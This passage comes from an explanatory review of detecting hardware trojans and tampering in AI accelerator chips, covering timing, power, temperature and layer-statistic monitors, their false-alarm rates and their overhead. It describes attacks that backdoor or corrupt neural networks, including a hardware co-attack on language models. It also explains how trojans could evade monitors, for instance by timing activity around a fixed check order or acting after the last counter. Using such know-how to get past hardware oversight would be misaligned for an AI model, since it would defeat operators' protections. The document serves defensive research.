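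They then simulated 200 chips with each of four trojans, allowing gate delays to vary by up to 7.5% either way. Three of the trojans compared two internal signals and changed a value when the signals matched. Each took up 0.13% of the area, and the test caught every one, wherever in the circuit it was placed. The fourth trojan was a counter that took up 0.76% of the area, yet the test caught only 36% of the chips that contained it. Each comparator added a gate to a signal's path, while the counter only drew its input from an existing wire, which slowed the signal slightly.

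Where a trojan connects to the circuit can therefore matter more than its size. A trojan that leaks data by radio, for example, can read a signal without altering it and have little effect on timing. Jin and Makris do not report how often the test would reject a new trojan-free chip, so the 100% detection rate is hard to judge.

Measuring such small delays on a real chip takes extra circuitry. One approach in the UNM slides adds a second storage element beside the normal one at the end of a path and gives it a slightly earlier clock. The inspector moves this clock earlier in steps of 10 to 100 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) until the two elements store different values. The signal then arrives just too late for the second element, so the size of the shift gives the delay. A later design measures delays directly, to within about 25 picoseconds.

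### Oscillators and electromagnetic probes

Ring oscillators, the loops of gates used in some PUFs, can also detect trojans. An oscillator slows when its supply voltage drops. A trojan that switches nearby draws current and lowers that voltage slightly, so the oscillator completes fewer cycles in a given time. Counting over many cycles reduces measurement noise, and a network of oscillators across the die shows roughly where the extra current flows.

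The oscillators differ because of process variation, so the inspector has to look for an unusual pattern across the network. *PATCH-FFT* (Senevirathne and Rezaei, 2026) describes an earlier scheme that put an array of voltage sensors on the chip and used statistics from a whole batch to find unusual voltage drops. Such sensors have to be part of the original design, so they are not an option for most chips already in use. The foundry makes the sensors along with the rest of the chip, so it could alter them too.

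An electromagnetic probe needs no change to the chip. An inspector holds a small coil over the package and records the emissions from the circuits below. The probe picks up some parts of the chip more strongly than others, so a local change may stand out more than it would in the total supply current. But moving the probe slightly changes the recording, which can look like a difference between chips.

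### The reference-chip problem

All of these methods need some basis for predicting what an unaltered chip's measurements should be. The most direct source is a chip known to be unaltered, called a golden chip in the literature. Confirming that a chip is unaltered usually means opening it, so the inspector has to take all the measurements beforehand and can't repeat them on that chip afterward. The manufacturing process may also change slightly between batches, and unaltered chips from a later batch may then no longer match the old fingerprint.

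If the trojan was already in the design, no reference chip exists. Opening a chip and comparing it with the design would not reveal the trojan either, because the two would match.

Most methods described as free of reference chips still require the inspector to trust something else in the reference chip's place. Tahghigh and Salmani (2026), in *Reference-Free Spectral Analysis of EM Side-Channels for Always-on Hardware Trojan Detection*, give the example of He and colleagues, who compare a chip's electromagnetic emissions with a simulation built from its design. This method needs no physical reference, but the design has to be sound and the simulation accurate. Du and colleagues compare regions within a chip, but they set the pass limit using extensive simulation or chips known to be sound.

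Ismari and colleagues' 2016 method, as described by UNM, averages each path's delay over many chips and compares the result with a single simulation. Random variation averages out, but the effect of a trojan present in all the chips remains. In the earlier power example, the average of 22,500 chips would have a standard deviation of about 0.03 watts, a third of the trojan's extra draw. The simulation would have to be at least that accurate, and a trojan in only a few of the chips would change the average too little to detect.

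Detectors that use machine learning often need reference measurements for training rather than at the time of the test. Senevirathne and Rezaei's detector needs only one power trace from the chip under test, but they trained it on labelled traces from circuits with and without trojans. Sarker and Dofe, in *Unsupervised Detection of Ring-Oscillator Hardware Trojans via Autoencoder Power Analysis*, trained a neural network to reproduce the power traces of an unaltered encryption circuit on an FPGA. The network reproduced traces from the altered circuit much less accurately, so they could use the difference to detect the trojan. This method needs no examples of trojans for training, but it still needs clean traces.

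*An Enhanced Adaptive Graph Neural Network (AGNN) for Hardware Trojan Identification* (Bhunia, Kule and Rahaman, 2026) describes a neural network that looks for trojans in a list of a circuit's gates and connections, without physical measurement. The network learns from circuits with known trojans and labels each gate as normal or suspicious. On average it found 99.59% of trojan gates and wrongly flagged 0.02% of normal ones. Some of the published figures are inconsistent. For one circuit, the paper lists all nine trojan gates as found but gives a detection rate of 78%. The largest test circuit had fewer than 10,000 gates. The method could help a company check a circuit block bought from a vendor, but it would miss anything a foundry added afterwards, because the foundry's changes are not in the list.

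### Testing a chip without any reference

Tahghigh and Salmani go furthest in trying to do without a reference. They look for always-on trojans, which have no trigger and run whenever the chip does. They reason that a working circuit passes through many different stages, so its emissions should look different when an inspector analyses them over shorter or longer periods. An always-on trojan adds a steady signal that should look much the same whatever the period.

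Researchers placed a probe over a circuit running AES encryption and recorded 500 runs with a trojan in the circuit and 500 without it. They split each recording into short windows and calculated which frequencies were present in each window. They repeated this with several window lengths, and for each length they mapped the frequencies that stayed steady from run to run. They then fitted a mixture of bell-shaped curves to each map, using a statistical rule to set the number of curves. That number changed markedly with the window length when there was no trojan, but was lower and steadier with the trojan, at about three over the middle range of lengths.

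Tahghigh and Salmani's *Cross-Scale Persistence Analysis of EM Side-Channels for Reference-Free Detection* (2026) applied a refined version to AES on an Artix-7 FPGA, with two trojans. One leaked the encryption key through extra power use, and the other was a free-running 101-gate ring oscillator. The analysis allowed up to ten curves. The number of curves stayed near ten at every window length with the key-leaking trojan, but fell as the windows lengthened with the oscillator.

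Both papers describe the key-leaking trojan in the same way, but it lowered the number of curves in the first and raised it in the second. The trojan made the number steadier in both, but an inspector could not predict whether it would be high or low, and it is unclear how steady it must be to indicate a trojan. Tahghigh and Salmani could see the difference because they had recorded the same design with and without the trojan, a comparison that someone with a single suspect chip could not make. Neither paper gives a detection or false-alarm rate, or compares several copies of the same chip. The papers are evidence that always-on trojans can leave a recognisable trace, but they do not yet provide a test that an inspector could apply without a reference.

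### Detection rates in 2026

Senevirathne and Rezaei used a public set of power traces from AES circuits on a Spartan-6 FPGA, covering eight trojans that leak the encryption key. Their detector converts each trace, a series of power readings over time, into a spectrum that shows how much of the signal lies at each frequency. It then divides the spectrum into 79 short bands and classifies the trace with a transformer, a type of neural network that can relate any part of its input to any other.

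The detector classified 89.56% of traces correctly when the trojan was dormant and 92.31% when it was active. Accuracy for dormant trojans ranged from 77.3% for one that changes the leakage current to 100% for one that modulates the power supply. Before its trigger fires, the second trojan does not leak the key, but it does run a counter, which makes it easier to detect than a trojan with little electrical activity.

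Senevirathne and Rezaei trained a separate detector for each trojan and tested it on other traces of the same trojan. They left transfer from one trojan to another for later work. An inspector who does not know which trojan to expect would face a harder task than the one these figures measure.

Senevirathne, Vishwakarma and Rezaei (2026), in *Early Detection of Hardware Trojans Using Neural Controlled Differential Equations*, trained a model on clean traces to predict each power reading from the previous 50. Larger prediction errors suggest that the circuit has changed. To find the smallest change the model could detect, they added random noise to clean traces to simulate a dormant trojan. Accuracy was 55.7% when the noise was 1% of peak power, little better than chance, and rose to 80.2% at 3% and 92.2% at 5%. They warn that trojans with an effect below 3% of peak power may escape detection,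 and that a real trojan's signature may not resemble random noise.

| Study | What it examined | Detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tahghigh and Salmani, first paper | AES, one always-on trojan | No rate given | No rate given |
| Tahghigh and Salmani, second paper | AES on an Artix-7 FPGA, two always-on trojans | No rate given | No rate given |
| Senevirathne and Rezaei | AES on a Spartan-6 FPGA, eight trojans | 89.56% accuracy dormant, 92.31% active | Not given separately |
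| Senevirathne and colleagues | AES and a serial port circuit on an FPGA | 55.7–92.2% accuracy for simulated dormant trojans | Not given separately |
| Bhunia and colleagues | Gate lists of small test circuits | 99.59% of trojan gates | 0.02% of normal gates |

Accuracy combines missed trojans and false alarms in one number, so it is a poor guide to how a test would perform in practice. Alkurdi, Mohanty and Amsaad (2026), for instance, report 95% accuracy for a detection method that uses side-channel data from FPGAs. If one chip in 1,000 were altered, and a test with 90% accuracy made errors equally often on sound and altered chips, it would flag about 100 sound chips for every altered one it caught. A laboratory could open a few suspicious chips, but it could hardly open the tenth of every delivery that such a test would flag.

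The power studies also include very little process variation, the chip-to-chip differences that make trojans hard to find. Senevirathne and Rezaei say each circuit's traces in the public set came from a single FPGA, whereas Senevirathne and colleagues describe the set as covering two boards. Senevirathne and Rezaei tried to compensate by adding artificial variation to the test traces. Accuracy on dormant trojans fell from 89.56% to 88.71% with 5% variation, and to 80.42% with 20%. That is encouraging, but they generated the variation from a simple formula, and real chips may differ in ways that look more like a trojan.

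Attackers can also design trojans to blend into normal power traces.

None of the studies in the table used a commercial AI chip. Bhunia and colleagues cite a paper that is closer in subject, *ML-Based Hardware Trojan Detection in AI Accelerators via Power Side-Channel Analysis*, which Baltagi, Nasser and Baghdadi published in an IEEE journal in 2026. AI accelerators are a sensible next target because they repeat the same arithmetic many times, which gives an inspector many comparable traces.

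Data-centre GPUs pose further difficulties. The encryption circuits in these experiments ran one short calculation repeatedly, often with the same key and input. A GPU runs thousands of calculations at once and changes its clock speed and voltage with its workload and temperature. The memory stacks in its package also draw power. To compare two GPUs, an inspector would have to hold these conditions steady or correct for them, and the remaining error would have to be smaller than the trojan's effect.

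## Fingerprints of a chip's behaviour while it runs

A behaviour fingerprint helps an operator decide whether a chip is working as it normally does. A run-time monitor, a circuit or program that checks the chip while it runs, measures traits such as heat, supply voltage or the values inside a neural network. It compares them with readings taken when the operator trusted the chip.

Corrupted memory, faulty software, an active trojan and a natural defect can all change these readings. A behaviour fingerprint can thus reveal problems that leave the circuit intact, such as the memory bits flipped in the GPUHammer attack, but an alarm does not show which problem caused it.

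### Waiting for a dormant trojan to act

A factory tests each chip briefly with a limited set of inputs, so an attacker can choose a trigger that those inputs will almost never contain. In *Temperature Tracking*, Forte, Bao and Srivastava (2013) used a public test circuit whose trigger has an activation probability of 1.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. If that is the chance for each random input, a tester who tried a billion inputs a second for ten years would almost certainly not activate it. In *How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?* (2026), 50,000 to 100,000 random test inputs never activated a dormant hardware change aimed at language models.

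A run-time monitor operates throughout the chip's working life, so it is present when an attacker triggers a trojan. Forte and colleagues suggest that an owner could use a chip with a dormant trojan, then disable the chip or bypass the trojan if it became active.

Fingerprint monitoring works only if a trojan's payload changes something the monitor measures. There may be nothing to detect before the trigger occurs, so years without an alarm are weak evidence that a chip has no trojan. The alarm also comes after the payload has started to act, which may be too late if the payload needs only a moment to leak an encryption key.

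### Tracking temperature

Many processors already contain thermal sensors that help prevent overheating. Forte and colleagues proposed using them to detect active trojans, because a payload that changes the chip's power use also changes its temperature.

They divided a simulated chip into 320 regions and predicted the temperatures at each moment from those a moment before:

T[k] = A · T[k − 1] + B · P[k − 1]

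T lists the temperature of each region, and P lists the power in each region. A describes how heat spreads and escapes, and B describes how much a given power warms each region. A Kalman filter, a standard method for combining predictions with noisy measurements, predicts the temperatures from the expected power, compares them with the sensor readings and corrects its estimate.

When a chip works normally, the gaps between prediction and measurement are mostly random, so the product of one gap and the next averages about zero. An active trojan repeatedly makes the prediction wrong in the same direction, which pushes the average away from zero. The monitor averages the last 50 products and raises an alarm if the result stays beyond a limit for more than ten steps in a row.

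Forte and colleagues simulated five small circuits with trojans, including a serial port, an RSA encoder and a simple microcontroller. The filter detected four of the trojans in all 100 trials, usually within 40 milliseconds, and raised false alarms in at most 5% of trials. These four changed the circuit's total power by 28% to 72%. The filter almost never detected the fifth, which blocked incoming messages to the microcontroller and changed total power by only 1.5%.

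A simpler method compared each sensor's reading with its usual steady temperature and took a majority vote. It caught the same four trojans, but it raised false alarms in 45% to 79% of trials with four sensors and in none with 16 or 32.

Three of the four trojans lowered the power because they stopped part of the circuit from working. A payload that shut down a large part of an AI chip might be just as easy to detect. But a trojan that altered a few results would change a 500-watt chip's power by far less than 28%, or 140 watts. The simulations also left out process variation, so real chips would probably have higher false-alarm rates.

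### How BARE-AI takes a fingerprint

More recent monitors track the neural network's calculations. A network is a series of layers, each containing many neurons whose outputs go to the next layer. If the chip and the model are sound, each layer's outputs tend to follow a steady statistical pattern.

*BARE-AI* (Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) uses this pattern to detect flipped bits in a model's stored weights. It cites an earlier attack that cut a ResNet-18 image classifier's accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1% by flipping 13 of its 93 million bits. Swarup Bhunia co-authored both *BARE-AI* and *HAMLOCK*.

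Their design adds AI performance counters to the accelerator. These are small circuits that record statistics about each layer's outputs during normal use. One of the statistics is sparsity, the share of outputs that are close to zero:

S = (number of outputs a with |a| < ε) / (total number of outputs)

If 400 of a layer's 1,000 outputs are closer to zero than a small cut-off ε, the sparsity is 0.4. In the experiments, sparsity fell noticeably in damaged models.

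Another statistic, kurtosis, measures how much a few extreme values dominate:

K = average of (a − μ)⁴ / σ⁴

μ is the average output and σ is the standard deviation. Kurtosis is 3 for values that follow a bell curve. Suppose that a layer has 1,000 such outputs, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a damaged weight adds one output of 20. The average moves by only 0.02, but the kurtosis jumps from 3 to about 83.

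Before the chip goes into use, its maker or owner runs the intact model and deliberately damaged copies of it. The clean runs supply reference statistics for every layer. Both sets of runs train a classifier, a program that labels new readings as clean or damaged. During use, the classifier compares the current statistics with the stored ones, without needing a second copy of the model.

If the classifier raises an alarm, the system looks for the affected layers. For each layer, it calculates how far each statistic has moved as a fraction of its clean value, then averages the results. If sparsity falls from 0.5 to 0.4 and kurtosis rises from 3 to 6, the changes are 0.2 and 1.0, which average 0.6. The system flags layers whose average is unusually far above its normal level.

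The repair step measures how many standard deviations each weight in a flagged layer lies from the layer's clean average and replaces any weight beyond a set limit with that average. The system therefore stores only the clean average and standard deviation of each layer for the repair, but it cannot recover a weight's original value.

### Results on damaged weights

BARE-AI detected up to 98% of attacks on vision models and 74% to 95% of attacks on language models. False alarm rates were mostly 3% to 4% in the vision tests. Detection accuracy was 91.3% with a single random flip and 97.4% with eight flips.

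The result depends heavily on which bit changes. A 32-bit weight has one bit for its sign, eight for its exponent, which sets its scale, and 23 for its mantissa, which sets its precise value. Flipping the top exponent bit turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸, while flipping the lowest mantissa bit changes it by about one part in eight million. Rahaman and colleagues report these figures for the three groups:

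| Flipped bits | Detection accuracy | Missed attacks | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent | 95–98% | 1–2% | 2–3% |
| Sign | 90–93% | 5–7% | 5% |
| Mantissa | 70–75% | 15–20% | 10–15% |

Mantissa flips usually do little damage, so failing to detect them often matters little. The 74% figure is more troubling because it comes from an attack in which 200 flips reduced the accuracy of the language model BERT-Large from 91% to 1.25%. Testing the model on a few questions with known answers would have exposed this failure more reliably than the monitor did.

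Repair also worked better on vision models. A ResNet-50 classifier that had fallen from 75.3% accuracy to 5.2% recovered to 72.5%. Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, had fallen from 67.3% to 22% and recovered only to 27%.

Even vision models recovered poorly from one kind of attack. When 100 flips changed the signs of large weights, ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 93.1% to 29.3% and recovered only to 46.9%. A likely reason is that weights in a layer usually average close to zero, so changing a weight's sign leaves it about as far from the average as before. The repair step then cannot distinguish the changed weight from a sound one of the same size.

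These figures come from software that ran on an Nvidia RTX A6000 graphics card and imitated the counters. The software combined three classifiers, while the proposed chip would contain a much smaller neural network trained to imitate them. Rahaman and colleagues leave tests of the counters on an FPGA or finished chip to later work. One of the most informative measurements was the model's loss, and calculating it normally requires the correct answer to each input. That answer is rarely available when a chip is in use, so detection may be weaker then.

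Most importantly for hardware trojans, every attack changed bits in memory rather than altering a circuit. BARE-AI might notice a trojan that disturbed a layer's outputs the way damaged weights do, but nobody has tested this.

### Misleading inputs and supply voltage

In an earlier study, *Runtime Detection of Adversarial Attacks in AI Accelerators Using Performance Counters*, Rahaman, Chatterjee and Bhunia (2025) used much the same counters to look for adversarial images, which contain changes too slight for a person to notice but large enough to make a model give the wrong answer. They tested their system, SAMURAI, with three vision models and three sets of small images, and produced the adversarial images with a single method, DeepFool. Their best classifier was right 96% to 98% of the time.

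The weights and the chip were sound in all of these tests. The counters therefore react to strange inputs as well as to damaged weights, and an alarm could mean either.

*A Unified Hardware-based Threat Detector for AI Accelerators* (Yan, Qiu and Zhang, 2023) presents UniGuard, a detector developed for FPGAs. It works from outside the model. Its sensor sends a clock signal down a chain of small circuits. When the accelerator works harder, the supply voltage dips and the signal travels more slowly, so the distance it covers in a fixed time indicates how busy the accelerator is. A neural network then classifies the trace of these measurements as normal or as one of three kinds of attack.

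Yan and colleagues tested UniGuard on an FPGA version of Nvidia's open-source accelerator, running 400 small models that recognise handwritten digits. The tests included adversarial inputs, models with hidden backdoors, and queries designed to copy a model. UniGuard was right 94.0% of the time when adversarial inputs and copying queries counted as one class, and 87.9% when they counted separately. It wrongly flagged 2.6% of normal runs.

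The detector did less well on attacks absent from its training, detecting 83.1% of runs with a new kind of backdoor and 62.6% of the new adversarial inputs and copying queries. Moving the sensor elsewhere on the FPGA cut accuracy to 41–48%. Adding some traces from the new positions to the training data raised it to 70–91%. The fingerprint evidently depends on where the sensor is as well as on what the accelerator is doing.

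| Monitor | What it measures | What researchers tested | Detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature tracking (2013) | Heat across the chip | Five trojans in simulated circuits | Four of the five | 0–5% |
| UniGuard (2023) | Supply voltage | Adversarial inputs, backdoored models and copying queries | 94.0% accuracy | 2.6% |
| SAMURAI (2025) | Layer statistics | Adversarial images | 96–98% accuracy | Not given |
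| BARE-AI (2026) | Layer statistics | Flipped bits in stored weights | Up to 98% for vision models, 74–95% for language models | Mostly 3–4% for vision models |

Only temperature tracking was tested on altered circuits, and those circuits were simulated. The high percentages for the other monitors are evidence that they can detect attacks on models, inputs and memory, but those percentages are not detection rates for hardware trojans.

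### Two thousand false alarms for ten altered chips

As with tests of a chip's circuit, false alarms can far outnumber real ones when altered chips are rare. Suppose an operator has 100,000 chips, 10 of which are altered. Its monitor detects 98% of active payloads and wrongly flags 2% of sound chips. If all ten payloads are active during a check, the monitor will flag about 10 altered chips and 2,000 sound ones, so only about one alarm in 200 will be real.

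A rate of about 2% is realistic. BARE-AI sets its alarm threshold at two standard deviations above the average of clean readings, and if those readings followed a bell curve, 2.3% would exceed it by chance. A threshold of four standard deviations would flag only about three of the 100,000 chips, but it would also miss weaker attacks. Real readings may also include extreme values more often than a bell curve predicts.

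The operator could instead repeat the check or confirm each alarm with a second method. The figures below hold if the payload is active throughout and the second method detects 95% of altered chips and wrongly flags 1% of sound ones.

| Rule for taking a chip out of service | Altered chips flagged | Sound chips flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 9.8 | 2,000 |
| Three alarms in three checks, with independent errors | 9.4 | 0.8 |
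| Three alarms in three checks, when 1% of sound chips always cause an alarm | 9.4 | 1,000 |
| One alarm, confirmed by an independent second method | 9.3 | 20 |

Repeating a check filters out false alarms very well if they are independent of one another, but badly if their cause persists. A chip in a hot corner of the building, or one whose customer runs unusual work, would fail every check for the same innocent reason.

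The opposite rule, acting on every alarm, is impractical. With hourly checks, independent errors and a 2% false-alarm rate per check, it would flag about 38% of sound chips within a day.

Repeating the checks also works only if the payload is active each time. If a payload acts during only one check in 1,000, the ten altered chips will together cause about 0.2 alarms per round of checks, nearly all of them by chance. Requiring three alarms in a row would then discard almost every real detection.

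A second method helps most when it fails for different reasons from the first. After an alarm from BARE-AI, for example, the operator could hash the weights in memory and compare the result with the correct value. A mismatch would confirm that the weights had changed. If the hashes matched, the operator could rule out lasting damage to the weights, but not a trojan like that of Warnecke and colleagues, which acts inside the accelerator.

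The operator could look for that kind of trojan by comparing the chip's answers with another machine's, allowing for small rounding differences. The second machine should have a chip of a different design, since every chip of the first design may contain the same trojan. The operator also has to save the inputs that were in use when the alarm occurred, because one of them may be the trigger.

### Loading a new model

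A chip's fingerprint changes with the model it is running. In *Methods for Security and Functional Safety in Reconfigurable AI Accelerators*, Meyers (2026) uses the power traces of an FPGA accelerator to identify which neural network it is running. A monitor that still compared the chip against the old model's fingerprint would be likely to mistake an ordinary model update for an attack.

BARE-AI's classifier transfers fairly well, averaging 94.8% accuracy on other combinations of model and images after training on one. But it relies on how far each layer's statistics have moved from their values in clean runs, so each new model still needs its own clean runs. This is manageable for a camera updated twice a year, but harder for a cloud provider whose customers load models the provider has never seen.

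Any alteration already active during the clean runs becomes part of the reference, as it does when an identity fingerprint is enrolled. Taking the reference on a different, trusted machine avoids this problem for layer statistics, which should be nearly the same on any chip that runs the model correctly. It would not work for heat or voltage, which vary from chip to chip.

### Receiving an unusual input

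If a camera's reference comes from summer roads, its layer statistics will depart from normal in its first snowstorm, even though nothing is wrong with the chip. Meyers shows that voltage sensors on an FPGA can detect both hardware faults and inputs unlike the training data. Detecting both is useful for safety, since a model may be unreliable in either case, but an investigator has to work out which one occurred.

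Rahaman and colleagues leave BARE-AI's response to harmless changes in the inputs for later research. Its reported false-alarm rates therefore do not measure how often such changes, for example those caused by a snowstorm, would trigger an alarm.

An operator can remove this uncertainty by running a fixed set of test inputs at intervals and comparing the statistics with stored values. Any lasting difference must then come from the weights, the software or the chip. Fixed inputs are a good way to find damaged memory, but like the inputs in a factory test, they are very unlikely to contain a trojan's trigger.

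### Acting after the point of measurement

A monitor can miss a large effect if it measures the calculation too early. Suppose an accelerator has counters on every layer, and a trojan changes the final answer after the last counter's reading. Every statistic will match the reference, but the answer will be wrong.

HAMLOCK's payload is of this kind, since it alters the model's final result. *FINN-Tro* (2026) demonstrates a malicious change in an accelerator's final layer on a real FPGA board. Adding a counter at the output would narrow the gap, but a wrong answer can look statistically ordinary. For example, a traffic-sign classifier often correctly reports a right-of-way sign, and the counter provides no independent check on whether the image actually showed a stop sign.

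Heat and voltage sensors do not have to monitor a particular point in the calculation, because a payload draws power wherever it is, but they can miss small changes. HAMLOCK's circuit would add at most 0.01% to the power of the accelerator for ResNet-18, while temperature tracking missed a change of 1.5%. The counters would also miss a payload that leaks data without altering any answer, and a power sensor would detect such a payload only if it drew enough current.

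Sometimes the interference occurs in activity that the counters measure, but its effect is too small to stand out. In *(A)iSpy*, Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on SAMURAI-style statistics to find a malicious component in the software that runs a model. The detector was right 48% of the time, no better than guessing.

Checking final answers on a second machine covers changes anywhere in the first chip's calculation, but repeating every calculation doubles the work. An operator could recheck a random 1% of answers instead. If a trojan altered ten answers, the chance of rechecking at least one of them would be about 10%. The chance would reach 95% if the trojan altered about 300.

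## What makes a monitor lightweight and what it adds to other protections

A run-time monitor is lightweight if a chip can carry it without giving up much of its ordinary work. Research papers often summarise the cost as one percentage, but a monitor draws on several budgets at once, and exceeding any of them can make it impractical:

- Chip area is the silicon that the monitor occupies. Fewer dies fit on a wafer as each one grows.
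- Energy is what the monitor uses in addition to the chip's normal consumption.
- Delay is the extra time that each calculation takes.
- Memory holds the reference readings and the program that compares new readings with them.
- Measurement time is how long the chip has to stop its normal work for a check. The 2.9-second race that Tee and Happel used to identify GPUs would take up 0.08% of a chip's time if it ran once an hour, but 4.8% if it ran every minute.
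- Model accuracy can fall if the monitor changes anything. A monitor that only takes readings leaves the answers alone, while one that also repairs weights could damage a sound model after a false alarm.
- Changes to manufacture range from none, for a power meter on the outside, to a redesign of the chip.

### Batteries and data centres

In a battery-powered camera, energy and area are usually the tightest limits. The chip is small and cheap, so even a simple monitor takes up a noticeable share of it. If the accelerator were the only drain on a ten-hour battery, a monitor that raised energy use by 3% would shorten battery life by about 18 minutes. Delay may matter less, because a camera that takes 30 pictures a second has 33 milliseconds for each one and could slow a 20-millisecond calculation by 10% without missing a picture.

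Area is less of a problem for data-centre chips, which are much larger. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of small security blocks into each AI chip to prevent unauthorised use. Each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need fewer than 400 million, or under 0.5% of the transistors in a chip with 80 billion.

Delays matter much more in a data centre. If every calculation took 10% longer, an operator with 10,000 accelerators would need another 1,000 to do the same work. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, discuss hardware that would let AI developers prove how they use their chips. As a rough guess, they think developers could accept a 1–2% increase in cost in typical cases, 5% if regulations required it and 20% with high-level support. A 10% delay could therefore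 be too much for a data centre, even though it would hardly affect the camera.

If a monitor adds 3% to the power use of a 1,000-watt chip, it draws 30 watts, or 3 megawatts across 100,000 chips. The operator has to supply that power and remove the heat. Petrie and Aarne also want any added hardware to fit standard racks and cooling systems and to have little effect on communication between chips.

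False alarms become more disruptive when many chips work on one task. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues warn in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) that even rare false alarms could interfere with training on a cluster of thousands of chips. If each chip raised one false alarm a year and every alarm paused training, a run on 10,000 chips would stop about 27 times a day.

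Manufacturing changes also take a long time to reach the chips in use. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding a circuit to all leading accelerator designs might take one to four years. Older chips would stay useful for frontier AI development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years after the new ones went on sale. A monitor that needs new silicon would therefore take roughly four to eight years to cover the chips used for the most advanced models. Firmware and software changes are much faster, but they depend on the security of the existing hardware.

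### Comparing the costs

BARE-AI monitors the statistics of each layer's outputs, whereas two trojan defences use other methods. *Towards Hardware Trojan Resilient Convolutional Neural Network Accelerators* (Sun, Halak and Kazmierski, 2025) describes a defence that repeats the calculations of selected parts of an accelerator and compares the results. *MacLeR* (Khalid, Hasan and colleagues, 2020) measures the current in different parts of a processor through one shared connection.

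| Monitor | Added area | Added energy or power | Added delay | Source of the cost figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARE-AI, all counters | 3.4–3.9% | 2.4–2.6% | 9–12% | Monitor designed for a 28-nanometre process, accelerator size estimated |
| BARE-AI, 20 counters | Not given | Not given | 6.3% | Same |
| Sun and colleagues, selective redundancy | 6–10% | Not given | Not given | Designs compiled for an FPGA |
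| Sun and colleagues, time-shared version | 0.2–0.4% | Not given | Not given, but a full round of checks takes 52–148 clock cycles | Designs compiled for an FPGA |
| Khalid and colleagues | 0.025% or 0.15% | Under 0.07% or under 1% | Not given | Simulated 65-nanometre chip |

The percentages depend heavily on the size of the chip that carries the monitor. Rahaman and colleagues used design software to work out the area of BARE-AI's circuits, but they estimated the accelerator's area without building one. They took the published size of Eyeriss, a research accelerator made on a 65-nanometre process, estimated how large it would be at 28 nanometres, and then scaled it up for larger neural networks. The smallest accelerator came to about 2.3 square millimetres, against 0.08 for the monitor. If the real accelerator were 30% smaller than the estimate, the monitor's share would rise from 3.5% to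 5%.

BARE-AI's best detection rates and its low overhead also come from different versions of the monitor. The detection rates are for the larger software detector, while the overhead is for the tiny neural network, with layers of 16, 8 and 4 neurons, that would replace it on the chip. Using about 20 counters reduces the delay to 6.3%, with a detection accuracy of 93.6%. Rahaman and colleagues prefer this setting because more counters add delay but little accuracy.

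BARE-AI's overhead stays the same however many bits an attacker flips, while error-correcting codes need more check bits to handle more flips. A standard code stores 8 check bits with every 64 bits of data, an overhead of 12.5%, to correct one flipped bit and detect two. BARE-AI's fixed overhead is useful on a device with little memory to spare, but the method still misses many of the subtler flips.

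### Protecting only the most vulnerable parts

Sun and colleagues reduce the resources needed for checking by finding where a trojan would do the most harm. They assume the attacker works for the firm that assembles the chip's design or for the foundry, and can alter only one processing element, a small circuit that performs one kind of calculation.

Sun and colleagues designed accelerators for three compact image-recognition networks, MobileNetV2, ShuffleNetV2 and GhostNet, and trained the networks to recognise traffic signs. Most layers had 16 processing elements, four for the centre of the image, where the sign usually appears, and 12 for the edges. They put a trojan in one element at a time and measured how many signs the network misclassified.

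| Location of the active trojan | Signs misread |
|---|---|
| No trojan | 4–9% |
| Convolution, normalisation and fully connected layers, which do most of the arithmetic | 4–14% |
| Pooling layers, edge of the image | 8–12% |
| Pooling layers, centre of the image | 16–35% |
| Activation layers | 68–91% |
| Classification layer | 100% |

A pooling element keeps the largest of several neighbouring values, an activation element limits each value to between 0 and 6, and the classification element picks the class with the highest score. These circuits contain no multipliers, so they are much smaller than the ones that do most of the arithmetic. Copying the parts that caused the most errors therefore takes little extra circuitry.

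The first defence, selective redundancy, uses three copies of each vulnerable element in the accelerator. A voting circuit passes on the result that at least two of them produce, so a trojan in one copy has no effect. This adds 6% to 10% to the accelerator's area. Sun and colleagues say that voting on every element would add 99%, which seems low, since two extra copies of everything should add nearly 200%.

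The second defence uses the same extra copies to check different working elements in turn. The accelerator has two spare checking elements of each type, and in each clock cycle a controller selects one working element. The checking elements repeat its calculation, and a voting circuit finds the majority among the three results. If the working element's result differs from the majority, the controller replaces that element with a backup. The activation layers take the longest to check. ShuffleNetV2 has nine of them with 16 elements each, so checking every element once takes 144 cycles, plus four to finish the last one. At 100 megahertz, that is about 1.5 microseconds.

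The monitor therefore catches a trojan almost at once if it stays active, and needs 0.2% to 0.4% extra area. Testing only one of ShuffleNetV2's 144 activation elements per cycle keeps the area small, but the monitor can miss a trojan that acts briefly, because the chance of checking one particular wrong result is about 0.7%. Sun and colleagues check the elements in a fixed order, so an attacker who knew the order could design a trojan to stay inactive during its own element's turn. Choosing elements at random would prevent this, but the chance of catching a single wrong result would still be low.

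### When the attacker knows what is protected

An attacker who knew which elements were protected would avoid them. Sun and colleagues expected such an attacker to choose a pooling element that handles the edge of the image. Under that attack, the networks misread 9% to 14% of signs with selective redundancy and 5% to 14% with the time-shared version, which covers all the pooling elements. They misread 100% when an attacker could alter an unprotected classification element.

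That result depends on the trojans tested, which differed from layer to layer. The classification trojan picked the lowest score instead of the highest. The convolution trojan only made a multiplier less precise, in a circuit that already used approximate arithmetic. Convolution layers may look robust because this trojan was mild. One that replaced the multiplier's result with a very large number might do far more damage, and neither defence would check it. The ranking needs a test with the strongest trojan an attacker could fit into each layer.

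Voting also checks only whether an element calculates correctly from its inputs. The accelerator trojan of Warnecke and colleagues swaps the model's parameters as they enter the accelerator, so all three copies of a protected element would receive the same wrong values and agree on the result. Voting could also miss a trojan in a circuit block bought from a vendor, because every copy would contain it. Sun and colleagues exclude attacks by block vendors from their study.

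They also acknowledge that neither defence would do much against a trojan that leaks data without changing any results. An attacker could defeat selective redundancy by altering two copies of the same element or the voting circuit. The time-shared version would survive an attack on its voting circuit alone, because the backup elements would still calculate correctly.

### Sharing one current sensor

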